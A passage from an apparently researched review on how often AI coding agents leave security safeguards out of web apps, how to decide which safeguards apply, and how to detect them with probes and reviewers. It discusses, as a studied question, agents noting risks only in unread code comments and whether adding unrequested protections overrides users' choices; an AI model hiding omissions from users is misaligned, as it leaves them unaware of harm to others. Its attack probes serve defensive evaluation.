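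The study in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) left more room for omissions. In it, 44 professional programmers completed one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. One task was to connect securely to a server, and such a connection can work even if the program never checks that it has reached the right one. Copilot helped participants write working code, but the code wasn't significantly more secure. All participants knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts.

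The most useful comparison is by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They hired 159 programmers to write part of a Flask web app where users register, log in, and add and delete links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The table shows the share of working solutions with each weakness.

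| Weakness | No AI (47 solutions) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable to CSRF | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Nearly every solution was open to CSRF, with or without AI, so this gap is not peculiar to AI. The researchers had asked all participants to pay attention to security, but only four reported doing anything about CSRF. None of the 15 apps in Tenzai's test of coding agents had working CSRF protection either. Flask leaves this protection for the programmer to add, and a framework that supplies it by default would probably have led to far fewer vulnerable solutions in all three groups.

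Password storage was better with Gemini. Across the two Gemini groups, 17 of 91 solutions stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 of 47 without AI. A simple significance test gives p ≈ 0.006, although this difference was the largest of five. Overall security scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

Jost and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't, and did not test agents. Participants who used Gemini said they had adopted, on average, a little over half of its suggestions. Some people in the group without AI may have used it secretly. The researchers excluded seven who admitted using it but couldn't check the rest.

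### Human and AI code in the same projects

Another approach is to compare human and AI code from the same projects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and extracted 42,792 functions and 9,843 files that AI had probably written. They matched these with human code from the same project, in the same language and usually of similar size. They took the human code from before the project's first known use of AI, to avoid including unlabelled AI code.

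Mao and colleagues found small differences between AI-written and human-written code on more than 50 measures, and their security results varied by programming language. By contrast, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI-written code. Mao and colleagues suggest that programmers on real projects use AI carefully. If so, their sample consists of AI code that a person has chosen and perhaps corrected, which is quite different from vibe coding.

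This kind of matching is poorly suited to finding omissions. It can pair an AI-written login function with a human-written one, but if neither project limits login attempts, there is no attempt-limiting function to compare. None of these comparisons appears to count missing permission checks separately.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically lack matching human code. SecureVibeBench is a partial exception, but it can't show that agents are safer than people, because the researchers chose only tasks that a human had got wrong. A benchmark made only from agents' mistakes would be biased against agents.

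### Why OWASP's figures are not a human baseline

Deng and colleagues warn against directly comparing their 64% figure for broken access control with OWASP's 3.73% for web applications in general.

The samples differ. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) uses data from security companies and other contributors on 2.8 million applications. Somebody had tested these applications, so their owners may care more about security than the average vibe coder. The data also start in 2021 and aren't limited to human-written code, so some of the newer applications may be partly AI-written.

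The methods also differ. OWASP says its data are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically, which tends to exclude missing ownership checks. Deng and colleagues audited each app's source code for these missing checks.

The definition of the 3.73% is also unclear. OWASP describes it as the average share of tested applications with one or more of 40 weaknesses. In a blog post on the same list, rprescottstearns (2026) gives more detailed figures, with an average incidence of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15%. If a single weakness affected 20% of the applications tested for it, the share with at least one of the 40 could hardly be below 4%. The 3.73% is therefore probably an average across the individual weaknesses. If each of the 40 affected 3.73% of applications independently, the share with at least one would be

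1 − (1 − 0.0373)^40 ≈ 78%.

Weaknesses tend to occur together, so the true share is probably lower. Resilient Cyber's *the owasp top 10 gets modernized* notes that OWASP has also stated that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control. The 64% for AI-built apps could look far worse or considerably better than the general figure, depending on which general figure is used.

### A fair comparison

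A fair test would give people and agents the same security-neutral prompt, for instance the request for the notes app, and have both build a complete app in the same framework. It would need at least three groups:

- programmers working without AI
- programmers who use a coding agent and read its code
- people who use the same agent and accept its code unread

The difference between the last two groups would show how much it helps to have a programmer read the code.

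The programmers must not know that the test is about security, because a single instruction made such a difference in the password studies. The researchers would need to use a cover story and explain the real purpose afterwards, as Naiakshina and colleagues did with the freelancers.

Giving everyone the same time is difficult because an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person days. One solution is to set a generous deadline, let participants decide when they are done, and test each app at that point. Each app would then be reviewed in the same way by someone who doesn't know who or what wrote it, and tested again with the same behavioural probes, such as having Ana request Ben's note.

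If one group omitted a safeguard in 70% of its apps and the other in 90%, the study would need only about 62 apps per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For comparison, Jost and colleagues had 53 people per group. The study would need more apps if the difference were smaller or if each person built several.

Nobody appears to have run this comparison, but researchers have studied agents and human programmers separately. Andročec had two agents build apps from 100 fixed specifications, which human programmers could use too. The freelancer study describes a 2007 contest in which Lutz Prechelt had professional teams build web applications in three programming languages. Other researchers later examined the code and found that the teams almost never used the password protection their frameworks offered. Jost and colleagues came closest to comparing agents with human programmers,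 but they told everyone to consider security and had no group that accepted an agent's code without reading it.

Recruiting the group that works without AI is getting harder. In a pilot for the study by Jost and colleagues, one participant quit after learning that AI was not allowed. Mousavi and colleagues excluded five people for breaking the rules, some of whom they suspected of secretly using AI.

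### Does the setting matter more than the rate?

Even if people and agents omit safeguards equally often, human teams may release safer software because they review code and test it before release. If *o* is the share of apps that lack a safeguard when the builder finishes, and *d* is the share of those gaps that someone finds and fixes before release, then the share released without the safeguard is

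*o* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a team leaves CSRF protection out of 90% of its apps but fixes two thirds of these gaps before release. It then releases 30% of its apps without the protection. An agent that leaves it out of only 50% of apps does worse if its user never checks, because all of those apps go online unprotected.

In the freelancer study, a simple check led more freelancers to hash passwords. Of the 22 whose job description didn't mention secure storage, four hashed the passwords at first, and 15 had done so after the client's request. But the client had to look in the database and recognise that the passwords were in plain text. Someone who doesn't know what a stored password should look like wouldn't have made that request.

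Some of the students had counted on such a check. One said that at a company he would ask his supervisor, because "there is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things."

Real reviews are less reliable than this argument assumes. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people who read the code with a specification found only 56% of the omissions. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had submitted to software projects. The projects accepted many of the flawed changes, and often rejected changes for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most trust AI-written changes less at first but check them in largely the same ways as human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*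 (2026) compares review activity for the two kinds of change within the same projects, but doesn't measure whether the reviews catch faults. No good estimate of *d* exists yet for missing safeguards in today's teams.

The argument about setting is also about how much review code gets, whoever writes it. A company can review an agent's work as carefully as an employee's, and a freelancer working alone for a small business may get no more review than a vibe coder. The relevant comparison for AI-generated code depends on what the person would otherwise have used. If they would have hired such a freelancer, the comparison is with the freelancer's code, and 15 of the 22 freelancers given no security instruction first delivered code that stored passwords in plain text. If they would have used an established notes service, the comparison is with that service, which probably has people whose job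 is to look for such gaps.

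## Deciding which safeguards a program should have had

A safeguard counts as missing only if the program should have had it, so an evaluator needs to decide which safeguards to expect before calculating an omission rate. For the notes app, the evaluator could base that decision on a general security standard, an analysis of how people might misuse this app, a version built by experts, or the judgement of several reviewers.

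### A general standard

OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* is a long list of security requirements for web applications, which OWASP presents as a basis for testing and for developers to work from. Version 5 has 17 chapters, with separate ones for authentication, session management and authorization, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. Each requirement belongs to one of three cumulative levels, so an app at level 2 also has to meet the level 1 requirements.

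These four requirements come from a summary on a programming blog, *OWASP : Application Security Verification Standard*:

| Requirement | Level | Does it fit the notes app? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1: passwords have at least 8 characters, and preferably 15 | 1 | Yes |
| 6.2.4: the app checks new passwords against the 3,000 most common ones | 1 | Yes |
| 6.2.12: the app checks passwords against a list of stolen ones | 2 | Only if the app belongs at level 2 |
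| 6.6.4: the app limits how many login approval requests it sends to a phone | 3 | No, because it sends none |

The request for the notes app includes none of this, so the expectations can come from the standard instead. Most of Ong and Vikati's apps would fail the first requirement because they accepted a one-letter password.

The number of requirements that apply to an app depends heavily on the level chosen. arc42 puts about half of the requirements at level 2 and 30% at level 3, which leaves about 20% for level 1. Moving an app from level 1 to level 2 therefore raises the share that applies from about 20% to 70%. Adversis' interactive guide, *OWASP ASVS*, recommends level 1 for prototypes and level 2 for apps that handle personal data, but a notes app that someone vibe-coded in an afternoon fits both descriptions. arc42 still calls level 1 a minimum baseline, but Yardeni (2026), in training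 slides on version 5, explains that the levels are now relative and based on risk. If two assessors judge the risk differently, and one chooses level 1 and the other level 2, they will disagree about whether half of the requirements apply.

A general standard also can't specify an app's access rules, such as the rule that only Ben may read Ben's notes. It can only require the app to enforce them.

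### A threat model of the app

Threat modelling can supply that rule because it starts from the particular app. The assessor lists what is worth protecting, who might misuse it and how, and what would stop them. A short threat model of the notes app might look like this:

| Who | What they might do | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor without an account | Delete a note by guessing its address | A login check |
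| Ana | Read Ben's note by changing the number | An ownership check |
| A password guesser | Try thousands of passwords on Ben's account | A cap on login attempts |
| Another website | Make Ben's browser delete his note | CSRF protection |
| A thief with a copy of the database | Try Ben's password on his email account | Password hashing |

This method depends on what the assessor can think of. Someone who has never heard of cross-site requests will leave out the fourth row, and the finished table won't show that it is missing. An AI agent had the same difficulty in SusVibes when it had to identify the relevant weakness itself.

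A threat model can also lead to excessive requirements. An assessor who imagines a determined spy might require the app to encrypt every note with a key that only the note's writer holds. That could be sensible for a journalist's notes on sources, but it would be excessive for shopping lists, and it would make a forgotten password unrecoverable. Assessors who start from scratch will probably list quite different safeguards. They should agree more if they start from the same standard and the same description of who will use the app.

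### Expert versions and panels of reviewers

Experts can also build the notes app themselves, and the evaluator can then check which protections their version includes. CWEval does this for single functions, with a secure solution to every task. A reference version gives a concrete example of the expected protections and shows that a program can include them without breaking the requested features.

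The experts' version also contains their habits. If it prevents CSRF with a hidden form value, an evaluator who looks for that value will wrongly fail an app that instead checks which site each request came from. Tests derived from one solution have the same weakness, so five engineers had to revise many of the security tests in SusVibes. Several independent versions would help, since a protection that every expert includes is less likely to be a personal habit.

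The experts need to know that security matters, because ordinary practice is a poor guide to which safeguards a program should have, as the freelancers who stored passwords in plain text showed. If "what a competent programmer would do" meant what programmers usually do, a safeguard that nearly everyone forgets would never count as missing.

A panel of reviewers can catch one person's lapses, provided its members first work separately. Suppose two reviewers label 20 possible safeguards for the notes app. One labels ten as required, six as optional and four as inapplicable, while the other has eight, eight and four. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. By chance alone they would agree on

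0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 36%,

so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69.

Reviewers in Deng and colleagues' audit reached an agreement of 0.87, but they had the easier task of reading the same report on a particular fault and judging whether it was exploitable. Deciding which safeguards an app should have leaves more room for disagreement. For example, reviewers could easily disagree about whether the documents in Datadog's portal should have been private.

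Reviewers' instructions also affect which missing safeguards they report. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, GPT-4o checked for several weaknesses, including missing authentication, and was told to report only what it detected with high confidence and to make no assumptions beyond the code and its description. This limits false alarms, but a reviewer who follows such instructions strictly will overlook many unmentioned safeguards, because a missing login check counts as a fault only if someone assumes the page is private.

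None of these methods is enough alone. A standard is best for recalling common protections, and a threat model is best for finding the rules specific to one app. Assessors can then use expert versions to check whether the combined list is achievable, and independent reviewers to identify which entries are matters of opinion.

### When a safeguard does not apply

An app needs CSRF protection only if the browser automatically attaches the user's login to requests. Ong and Vikati's 12 apps expected the login token in a request header instead, so an evaluator who checked them for CSRF protection could have reported 12 missing safeguards that the apps hardly needed. The same design makes protection against malicious scripts more important, since a malicious script on the page may be able to read and steal a token that the app's own script can read.

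A public noticeboard should let anyone read notices without a permission check, but it needs a check on deleting them, or any visitor could remove other people's notices. Each expected safeguard therefore has to be defined for a specific action, because "access control" is too broad to be either applicable or inapplicable.

If a proxy limits login attempts, the notes app still needs protection from password guessing, so an evaluator should mark the cap as applicable and record that the proxy supplies it. The proxy's limit may be too weak. If it allows five attempts a minute from each network address, an attacker with a thousand addresses can make 5,000 guesses a minute against Ben's account.

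Whether a safeguard applies often depends on choices the agent has not yet made. The request for the notes app doesn't specify whether to send the login in cookies or headers, or even whether the app stores passwords, since people could log in through another service. An evaluator can write down a condition in advance, such as "if the browser attaches the login automatically, the app needs CSRF protection", and check it after the build. An agent that avoids the danger by choosing a safer design then isn't penalised for leaving out the usual defence.

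### Should an AI add protections that nobody requested?

The usual argument for counting any unmentioned safeguard as missing is that a competent builder supplies ordinary protections without being asked, as an electrician fits a fuse. Some people would object that the agent built what the user asked for, but a customer doesn't know which fuse to request and hires an electrician largely for that knowledge. A vibe coder is in a similar position with CSRF protection. Some safeguards also take little work to add, such as a login limit, which needs only a few lines of code.

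The fuse comparison has limits. Wiring rules usually specify what an electrician must do, but the builder of a small web app has no equally settled list. A fuse also does nothing until there is a fault, while some software protections affect people every day. If the notes app locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows Ben's username can keep him out of his notes by deliberately guessing wrong. Additions also need maintenance, including the extra packages that agents installed when Andročec's prompt included a security paragraph.

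People may also choose to go without a safeguard. The couple who put their plans for a Belgian holiday on an open page may have wanted it open, in which case an agent that added a login would have overridden their choice. But they were mostly risking their own privacy, whereas Ben did not choose the notes app's design and can't see from its pages whether Ana can read his notes. The case for adding a safeguard unasked seems strongest when people who had no say in the request would bear the harm.

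OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both give some support to each side. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. Care, one of the Spec's five values, sounds much like the electrician's duty. It includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

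But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was blunter, telling models to consider implicit goals but never to pursue goals "that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". On a strict reading of that rule, the words "their notes" require the ownership check, but nothing in the request requires a cap on login attempts.

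Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to meet implicit standards that the user might not mention even if asked about their goals. A limit on login attempts in a new app could be such a standard. However, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, the document says it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An agent building a login would therefore have more reason to add a limit than one asked only to change the colour of the login button.

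Askell and colleagues also want the model to respect the user's decisions about "things within their own life and purview". It is debatable whether other people's notes fall within the purview of the person who asked for the app. Neither company's document lists the safeguards a web app needs, and OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. An evaluator can use such documents to check whether an expectation is unfair to the agent, but can't derive the whole list of safeguards from them.

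### Asking the user, or leaving it out openly

Instead of silently adding or omitting a safeguard, an agent can ask the user. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI's October 2026 Spec favours checking with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. But asking too many questions would defeat the purpose. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to avoid trivial clarifying questions and warned that repeated requests for confirmation can teach people to approve everything.

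The best questions for the agent to ask are about facts that only the user knows. "Do you want row-level security?" is a bad question for someone who has never heard of it, but "Should anyone except the writer be able to read a note?" is easy to answer, and the answer determines the access rule. The agent doesn't need to ask whether to hash passwords, since almost nobody has a reason to refuse.

The agent can also leave out a safeguard and tell the user. Agents in Deng and colleagues' replay experiment sometimes noted a risk in a comment, but that is hardly a disclosure if the user never opens the file. A useful notice would appear in the agent's reply and describe the consequence: "Anyone can try unlimited passwords on your login page, so don't share the address yet." This is reasonable for an optional safeguard or an early prototype. It is much weaker for something like the ownership check,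 because the warning reaches the person who asked for the app but not Ben.

### Who is responsible for the gap?

The model's maker, the platform that hosts the app and the person who publishes it could each have kept a safeguard from being left out. The maker can change what the model adds by default to every app, but doesn't know what any one app is for. The platform controls the hosting defaults and can scan an app before it goes online. The person who publishes the app knows whose data it will hold and decides whether strangers can reach it, but may not be able to tell when a check is missing.

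Lovable disputes CVE-2025-48757, arguing that customers accept responsibility for their own apps' data. This argument is more convincing for a customer who ignored a clear warning than for one who had no way of knowing about the risk. Responsibility could reasonably depend on what each party knows and controls, so companies would bear more of it when their product is meant for people who can't read code.

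The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to deliver the products it covers "with a secure by default configuration" and to protect them from unauthorised access, for example through authentication. These duties apply where relevant, based on a risk assessment, so the law combines a general list with something like a threat model. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to a different default configuration for a tailor-made product, but the clause on unauthorised access has no such exception.

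The Act defines a manufacturer as whoever markets a product under their own name, even if they had others design or develop it, according to Springlex, an annotated copy of the Act. The manufacturer of a notes app written by an AI would therefore seem to be the person who sells it, not the model's maker. The Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a free app for a few friends would normally fall outside it.

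The notes app would probably fall outside the Act even if its owner charged for it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's guidance, the Act generally doesn't cover a web application that people use only through a browser, but it does cover an app they install on a phone. If the notes app had a phone version that needed the server to work, the Act would also cover the server. The same missing ownership check could therefore breach the Act if the app had a phone version, but not if it ran only in a browser. In either case, European data protection law can still require the owner to secure personal data.

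The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026) confirms that the Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. The guidance is not binding. Products already on the market by that date must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards. For now, the Act is more useful to an evaluator as a sign of what lawmakers consider a reasonable default than as a test that most vibe-coded websites have to pass.

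### A rule for labelling safeguards

An evaluator should label the safeguards before any agent writes code. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to expect whatever the first few apps happen to contain, or to excuse whatever they all lack. The following procedure draws on the methods above:

1. Write down the facts about the app: who will use it, whose data it will hold, what is meant to be public and where it will run. Where the request leaves something open, choose an answer and record it as an assumption.
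2. List possible safeguards from a standard and a threat model. Describe each as a protection, such as "only the writer can read a note", so that any mechanism can satisfy it.
3. Give each safeguard a condition. If the facts rule the condition out, label the safeguard inapplicable. If it depends on the agent's design, keep the condition and check it after the build.
4. Label the safeguard required if the request states or implies it.
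5. Also label it required if a realistic attack could seriously harm someone other than the person making the request, and the agent can add the protection without removing or changing a requested function.
6. Label everything else optional.

The table applies the rule to the notes app and to a noticeboard. Anyone can read the noticeboard, but members log in with a password to post and delete their own notices.

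| Protection | Condition | Notes app | Noticeboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the writer can read an entry | Entries are private | Required | Inapplicable |
| Only the writer can delete an entry | Users can delete entries | Required | Required |
| Attackers can't guess passwords without limit | People log in with passwords | Required | Required |
| The database doesn't reveal passwords | The app stores passwords | Required | Required |
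| Other sites can't forge a user's requests | The browser attaches the login automatically | Required if so | Required if so |
| The browser blocks unexpected scripts | The app has web pages | Optional | Optional |
| The app rejects stolen passwords | People choose passwords | Optional | Optional |
| The app limits approval requests to phones | The app sends such requests | Inapplicable | Inapplicable |

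Some of these labels are debatable. Password hashing and the header that blocks unexpected scripts both matter mainly after something else has gone wrong. They are labelled differently because stolen passwords can open people's accounts on other services, while the header backs up the ordinary handling of text. A reviewer who considers malicious scripts a serious danger could fairly label the header required, particularly in an app where users read each other's entries.

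At least two reviewers should apply the rule separately, seeing the request and the recorded facts but none of the finished apps. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether notes are private, the evaluator should make the assumption in the first step clearer. If they agree on the facts but disagree about how important a safeguard is, the evaluator can label it optional, so that the omission rate counts only the clearer cases. The evaluator should also keep the original labels, because an agent's score might change a lot if the stricter reviewer were right.

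An agent may also add a feature that nobody foresaw, such as a button for sharing notes. The reviewers should then label the safeguards for that feature by the same rule, before anyone tests whether the app has them.

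## Detecting missing safeguards and scoring them

Even after an evaluator has listed the safeguards an app needs, finding out which ones are missing is difficult because every method of checking overlooks some gaps and reports others that don't exist.

### Benchmarks that already count missing protections

The closest existing benchmark is *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), from the compliance-software company Vanta. It covers protections that an auditor would expect under SOC 2, a standard for how companies handle customers' data. Three Claude models each wrote four programs from prompts that didn't mention security. Each model then wrote the programs again from the same prompts with one added sentence saying that the data were sensitive and subject to SOC 2. Vanta finalized a checklist of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each program before any model wrote code.

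| Program | Checklist items met, neutral prompt | With the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database setup | 77–88% | 100% |
| Uploads with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| File storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

These scores depend heavily on the evaluator's decisions. Two of the file storage tools met 47% of their checklist, partly because they didn't turn on encryption or block public access. Amazon's storage service has done both by default for new storage areas since 2023, and crediting the tools with these protections raises their score to 60%. One login service scored either 89% or 96%, depending on whether the evaluator counted an item about cookie settings even though the service set no cookies.

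Vanta also searched the programs for insecure acts. It first looked for four kinds and found none in 16 programs. After adding five more kinds, it found a debugging page in the same files that let visitors run code on the server, and two download routes with no login check. A clean result from a short list is therefore weak evidence that a program is secure. Vanta read the code without running it and had each model write each program only once per prompt.

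*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* proposes a similar score, the share of applicable requirements that the code satisfies. In one of its experiments, a text search found rate or resource limits in none of the 28 web backends that a model wrote from the plain prompt, and in 16 of 28 after the model received a set of security requirements. A text search can't show whether those limits work. Singh and colleagues attacked running apps and marked each login protection as full, partial or absent, but they had only one app for each combination of tool and prompt.

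No published benchmark appears to combine neutral prompts, labels fixed in advance, repeated builds and tests of the running app.

### A procedure for measuring omissions

An evaluation that combines these parts could run as follows:

1. Write prompts for several kinds of app. Describe the functions and leave out the protections, along with hints such as "secure" or "production-ready".
2. Label the safeguards for each app as required, optional or inapplicable before any agent starts work. Save the prompts and labels in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. Andročec did this for 100 specifications by recording a digital fingerprint of the files.
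3. Have the agent build each app several times from a clean start, because identical runs give different results. Record the version of the tool as well as the model, since Claude Code went through ten releases during Andročec's experiment.
4. Run functional tests on every app.
5. Inspect each app's design to settle the conditional labels, such as whether the browser attaches the login automatically.
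6. Check every applicable safeguard, with a behavioural probe where possible and a reviewer otherwise.
7. Record each safeguard as working, ineffective, absent or undetermined, and note any that the hosting service supplies.
8. Repeat the builds with prompts that ask for each safeguard by name.

An app that refuses every request would pass every security test, so the evaluation also needs functional tests. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), many AI-written repairs stopped the attack but damaged normal functions, and some denied access to all users. The functional tests in *A.S.E 2.0* include ordinary requests, so code that denies everything fails them.

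Functional tests can also fail an app because of its safeguards. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, one app failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the benchmark's test used `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret key the benchmark supplied. An evaluator can catch such conflicts by first running the tests on a well-protected version written by an expert.

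The "undetermined" category matters for a similar reason. In the same experiment, the benchmark could not determine whether ten of the 28 apps built with requirements were secure, compared with five of the 28 built without them. This was mainly because the stricter apps rejected inputs that the attacks needed. Counting those apps as secure would overstate the agent's performance, while counting them as insecure would penalise it for building apps that reject more inputs.

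### Behavioural probes

To test the ownership check in the notes app, the evaluator creates two accounts and has Ana request Ben's note:

```
log_in("ben")
address = create_note("violet-harbour-42")
assert "violet-harbour-42" in get(address)

log_in("ana")
assert "violet-harbour-42" not in get(address)
```

The probe looks for the odd phrase in the note because error messages differ from app to app. The third line confirms that the request reaches the note. Without it, a mistyped address would produce an error for Ana, and the app would seem protected. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) similarly confirms that a test can reach the relevant code before sending an attack.

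A deletion test should check the database afterwards, because an app can display an error and still delete the note. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* uses unique markers to test reading and database checks to test writing.

To test the cap on login attempts, the evaluator can send many wrong passwords to a test copy of the app and then immediately send the right one. If the login succeeds without a long delay, nothing effectively limited the guesses. The NIST guidance that Singh and colleagues gave their tools mentions a maximum of 100 consecutive failures, but Ong and Vikati's probe stopped after 20, so an app that locks an account after 50 failures would follow the guidance and still fail the probe. Trying 150 wrong passwords would avoid this error. The evaluator should then repeat the test with parallel requests and forged network addresses to check whether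 an attacker can bypass the limit.

Testing for CSRF requires a real browser that is logged in to the app and opens a page on another site. If the browser withholds the cookie, the evaluator should record that the browser supplied the protection. Password hashing isn't visible from outside, so the evaluator must create an account with a known password and check what the database stores.

The main weakness of probes is that they test only the routes the evaluator knows about. If the agent added a printable version of each note, a probe of `/notes/18` would not reveal that the print route lacks the check, so someone has to list the app's routes first. Agents also choose different addresses and form fields, so the evaluator must adapt the probes to each app. The prompt could specify the addresses, but that would add detail, and detailed requests led to more vulnerabilities in Deng and colleagues'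 replay experiment.

### Tools that compare similar code

Some tools infer a program's rules from its own code. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) developed this idea for systems code, whose rules are often unwritten. The method infers what the programmers must have believed and looks for contradictions. If a thousand pieces of code follow a pattern and one doesn't, the exception is probably a mistake.

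In the notes app, such a tool could flag a print route that lacks the ownership check the other routes have, but it would find nothing if every route lacked the check. It would also usually fail to detect a missing cap on login attempts, because most apps have only one login route and there is nothing to compare it with.

*Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Sun, Xu and Su, 2011) infers a web app's access rules from its links. If administrators see a link to a page and ordinary users don't, the tool infers that the page is only for administrators. It then analyses the code to check whether an ordinary user could still open the page by entering its address directly. In the paper's example, the page for adding users lacks the access check that the page for deleting users has.

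This method compares a more privileged role with a less privileged one. Ana and Ben have the same role, so the tool would not report that Ana can read Ben's note. The method also assumes that users see only the links they are allowed to use. If an agent shows everyone a link for deleting users, the tool will infer that everyone is allowed to delete them.

Near and Jackson (2016), in *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, took the expected rules from a catalogue of common access patterns. The user of their tool, Space, matches the app's data types to those in the catalogue, and Space reports any way of reaching data that no pattern allows. Because the rules come from outside the app, this approach can in principle find a check that is missing everywhere in the app. On 50 popular Ruby on Rails applications, Space produced 33 reports, of which 23 were previously unknown bugs and ten were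 false alarms. An app with unusual but legitimate sharing rules would probably cause such false alarms.

### Reviewers with a checklist

AI reviewers can find missing access checks, but the results depend on how the evaluator directs them. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 publicly reported access-control faults from 25 open-source applications. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. An AI agent that explored each project freely found three. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and usually stopped because it judged the job finished. The same model found 18 when it examined each application's routes one at a time from a list. When it was also asked to state the rule for each route and construct a request that would break that rule, it found 19 and produced a third fewer reports.

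In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) told reviewers from the start which route to inspect. They used 69 pairs, each containing the same route before and after the developers fixed an access-control fault. All the methods in the table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the percentages are averages across 35 projects.

| Method | Faulty versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
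|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with access to the whole project | 92% | 12% |
| Codex CLI, with access to the whole project | 97% | 23% |
| The model alone, with an extract of the code | 47% | 11% |
| FLINT, the researchers' own tool | 85% | 27% |

The coding agents did far better here than the agent that explored freely in Duarte and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that these agents knew which route to examine, though the two tests also used different models and faults. A checklist can provide the same direction with specific questions, such as "Which line stops a logged-in user from deleting someone else's note?", instead of general ones like "Is this app secure?"

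The reviewer also has to verify that the line works. FLINT found a fault in a business-intelligence platform where the code for deleting a login token contains what looks like a permission check. In the notes app, the same mistake would look like this:

```
def delete_note(number):
    user = require_login()
    if not may_delete(user, owner=user):
        refuse()
    db.delete("notes", number)
```

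The check tests whether users may delete their own notes, so it passes for everyone, and the last line deletes whichever note the user chose. Yang and colleagues showed the original code to the model and asked for authorization flaws, but it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check. FLINT avoided this error by tracing where the compared values came from.

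Of the 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Yang and colleagues found with FLINT, 40 had no check at all and 41 had a check on the wrong object. FLINT also compares similar routes, as Engler and colleagues suggested, but that comparison accounted for only one of the 112.

AI reviewers raise many false alarms too. Duarte and colleagues' method produced an average of 77 reports per project. A second AI confirmed about half of those it checked, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. Results also change between runs. On the eight smallest cases, a single run found 68% of the faults on average, but only 50% appeared in all five runs. An evaluator should therefore confirm each reported absence with a probe before counting it.

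Human reviewers can test an app as well as read its code. In Andročec's earlier comparison of six apps, only manual testing revealed the most severe fault. But people also skip things, particularly items a tool has already passed. In Vanta's benchmark, people checked every item that a simple pattern search had failed, but not all of those it had passed. The search had passed a setting that deletes all data when someone removes the database outside production, because the code calculated the dangerous value instead of stating it.

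| Detector | What it tends to miss | What it tends to report wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural probe | Gaps in routes the evaluator doesn't know about | Safeguards that start to work only after the probe stops |
| Comparison with similar code | Safeguards absent from the whole app | Routes that differ for a good reason |
| Pattern search | Gaps hidden by code that contains the expected words | Safeguards written in an unusual way |
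| AI reviewer | Checks that look right but restrict nothing | Routes that are open by design |
| Human reviewer | Gaps in code that a tool has already passed | Protections that sit elsewhere in the project |

### Testing the detector with deleted safeguards

An evaluator can measure a detector's errors by giving it apps with known gaps. The method starts with apps that have working safeguards, confirmed by hand. The evaluator deletes one safeguard from a copy, checks that the app's functions still work, and runs the detector on both versions without revealing which is which. Two figures come out of this:

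- Sensitivity is the share of deleted safeguards that the detector reports as absent.
- Specificity is the share of intact safeguards that it doesn't report as absent.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) checks its own tests by running them on a secure program and on a version with a deliberate vulnerability. The secure program must pass all the tests, and the vulnerable version must still work but fail at least one security test. Both versions run three times in fresh environments, and the results must be the same each time.

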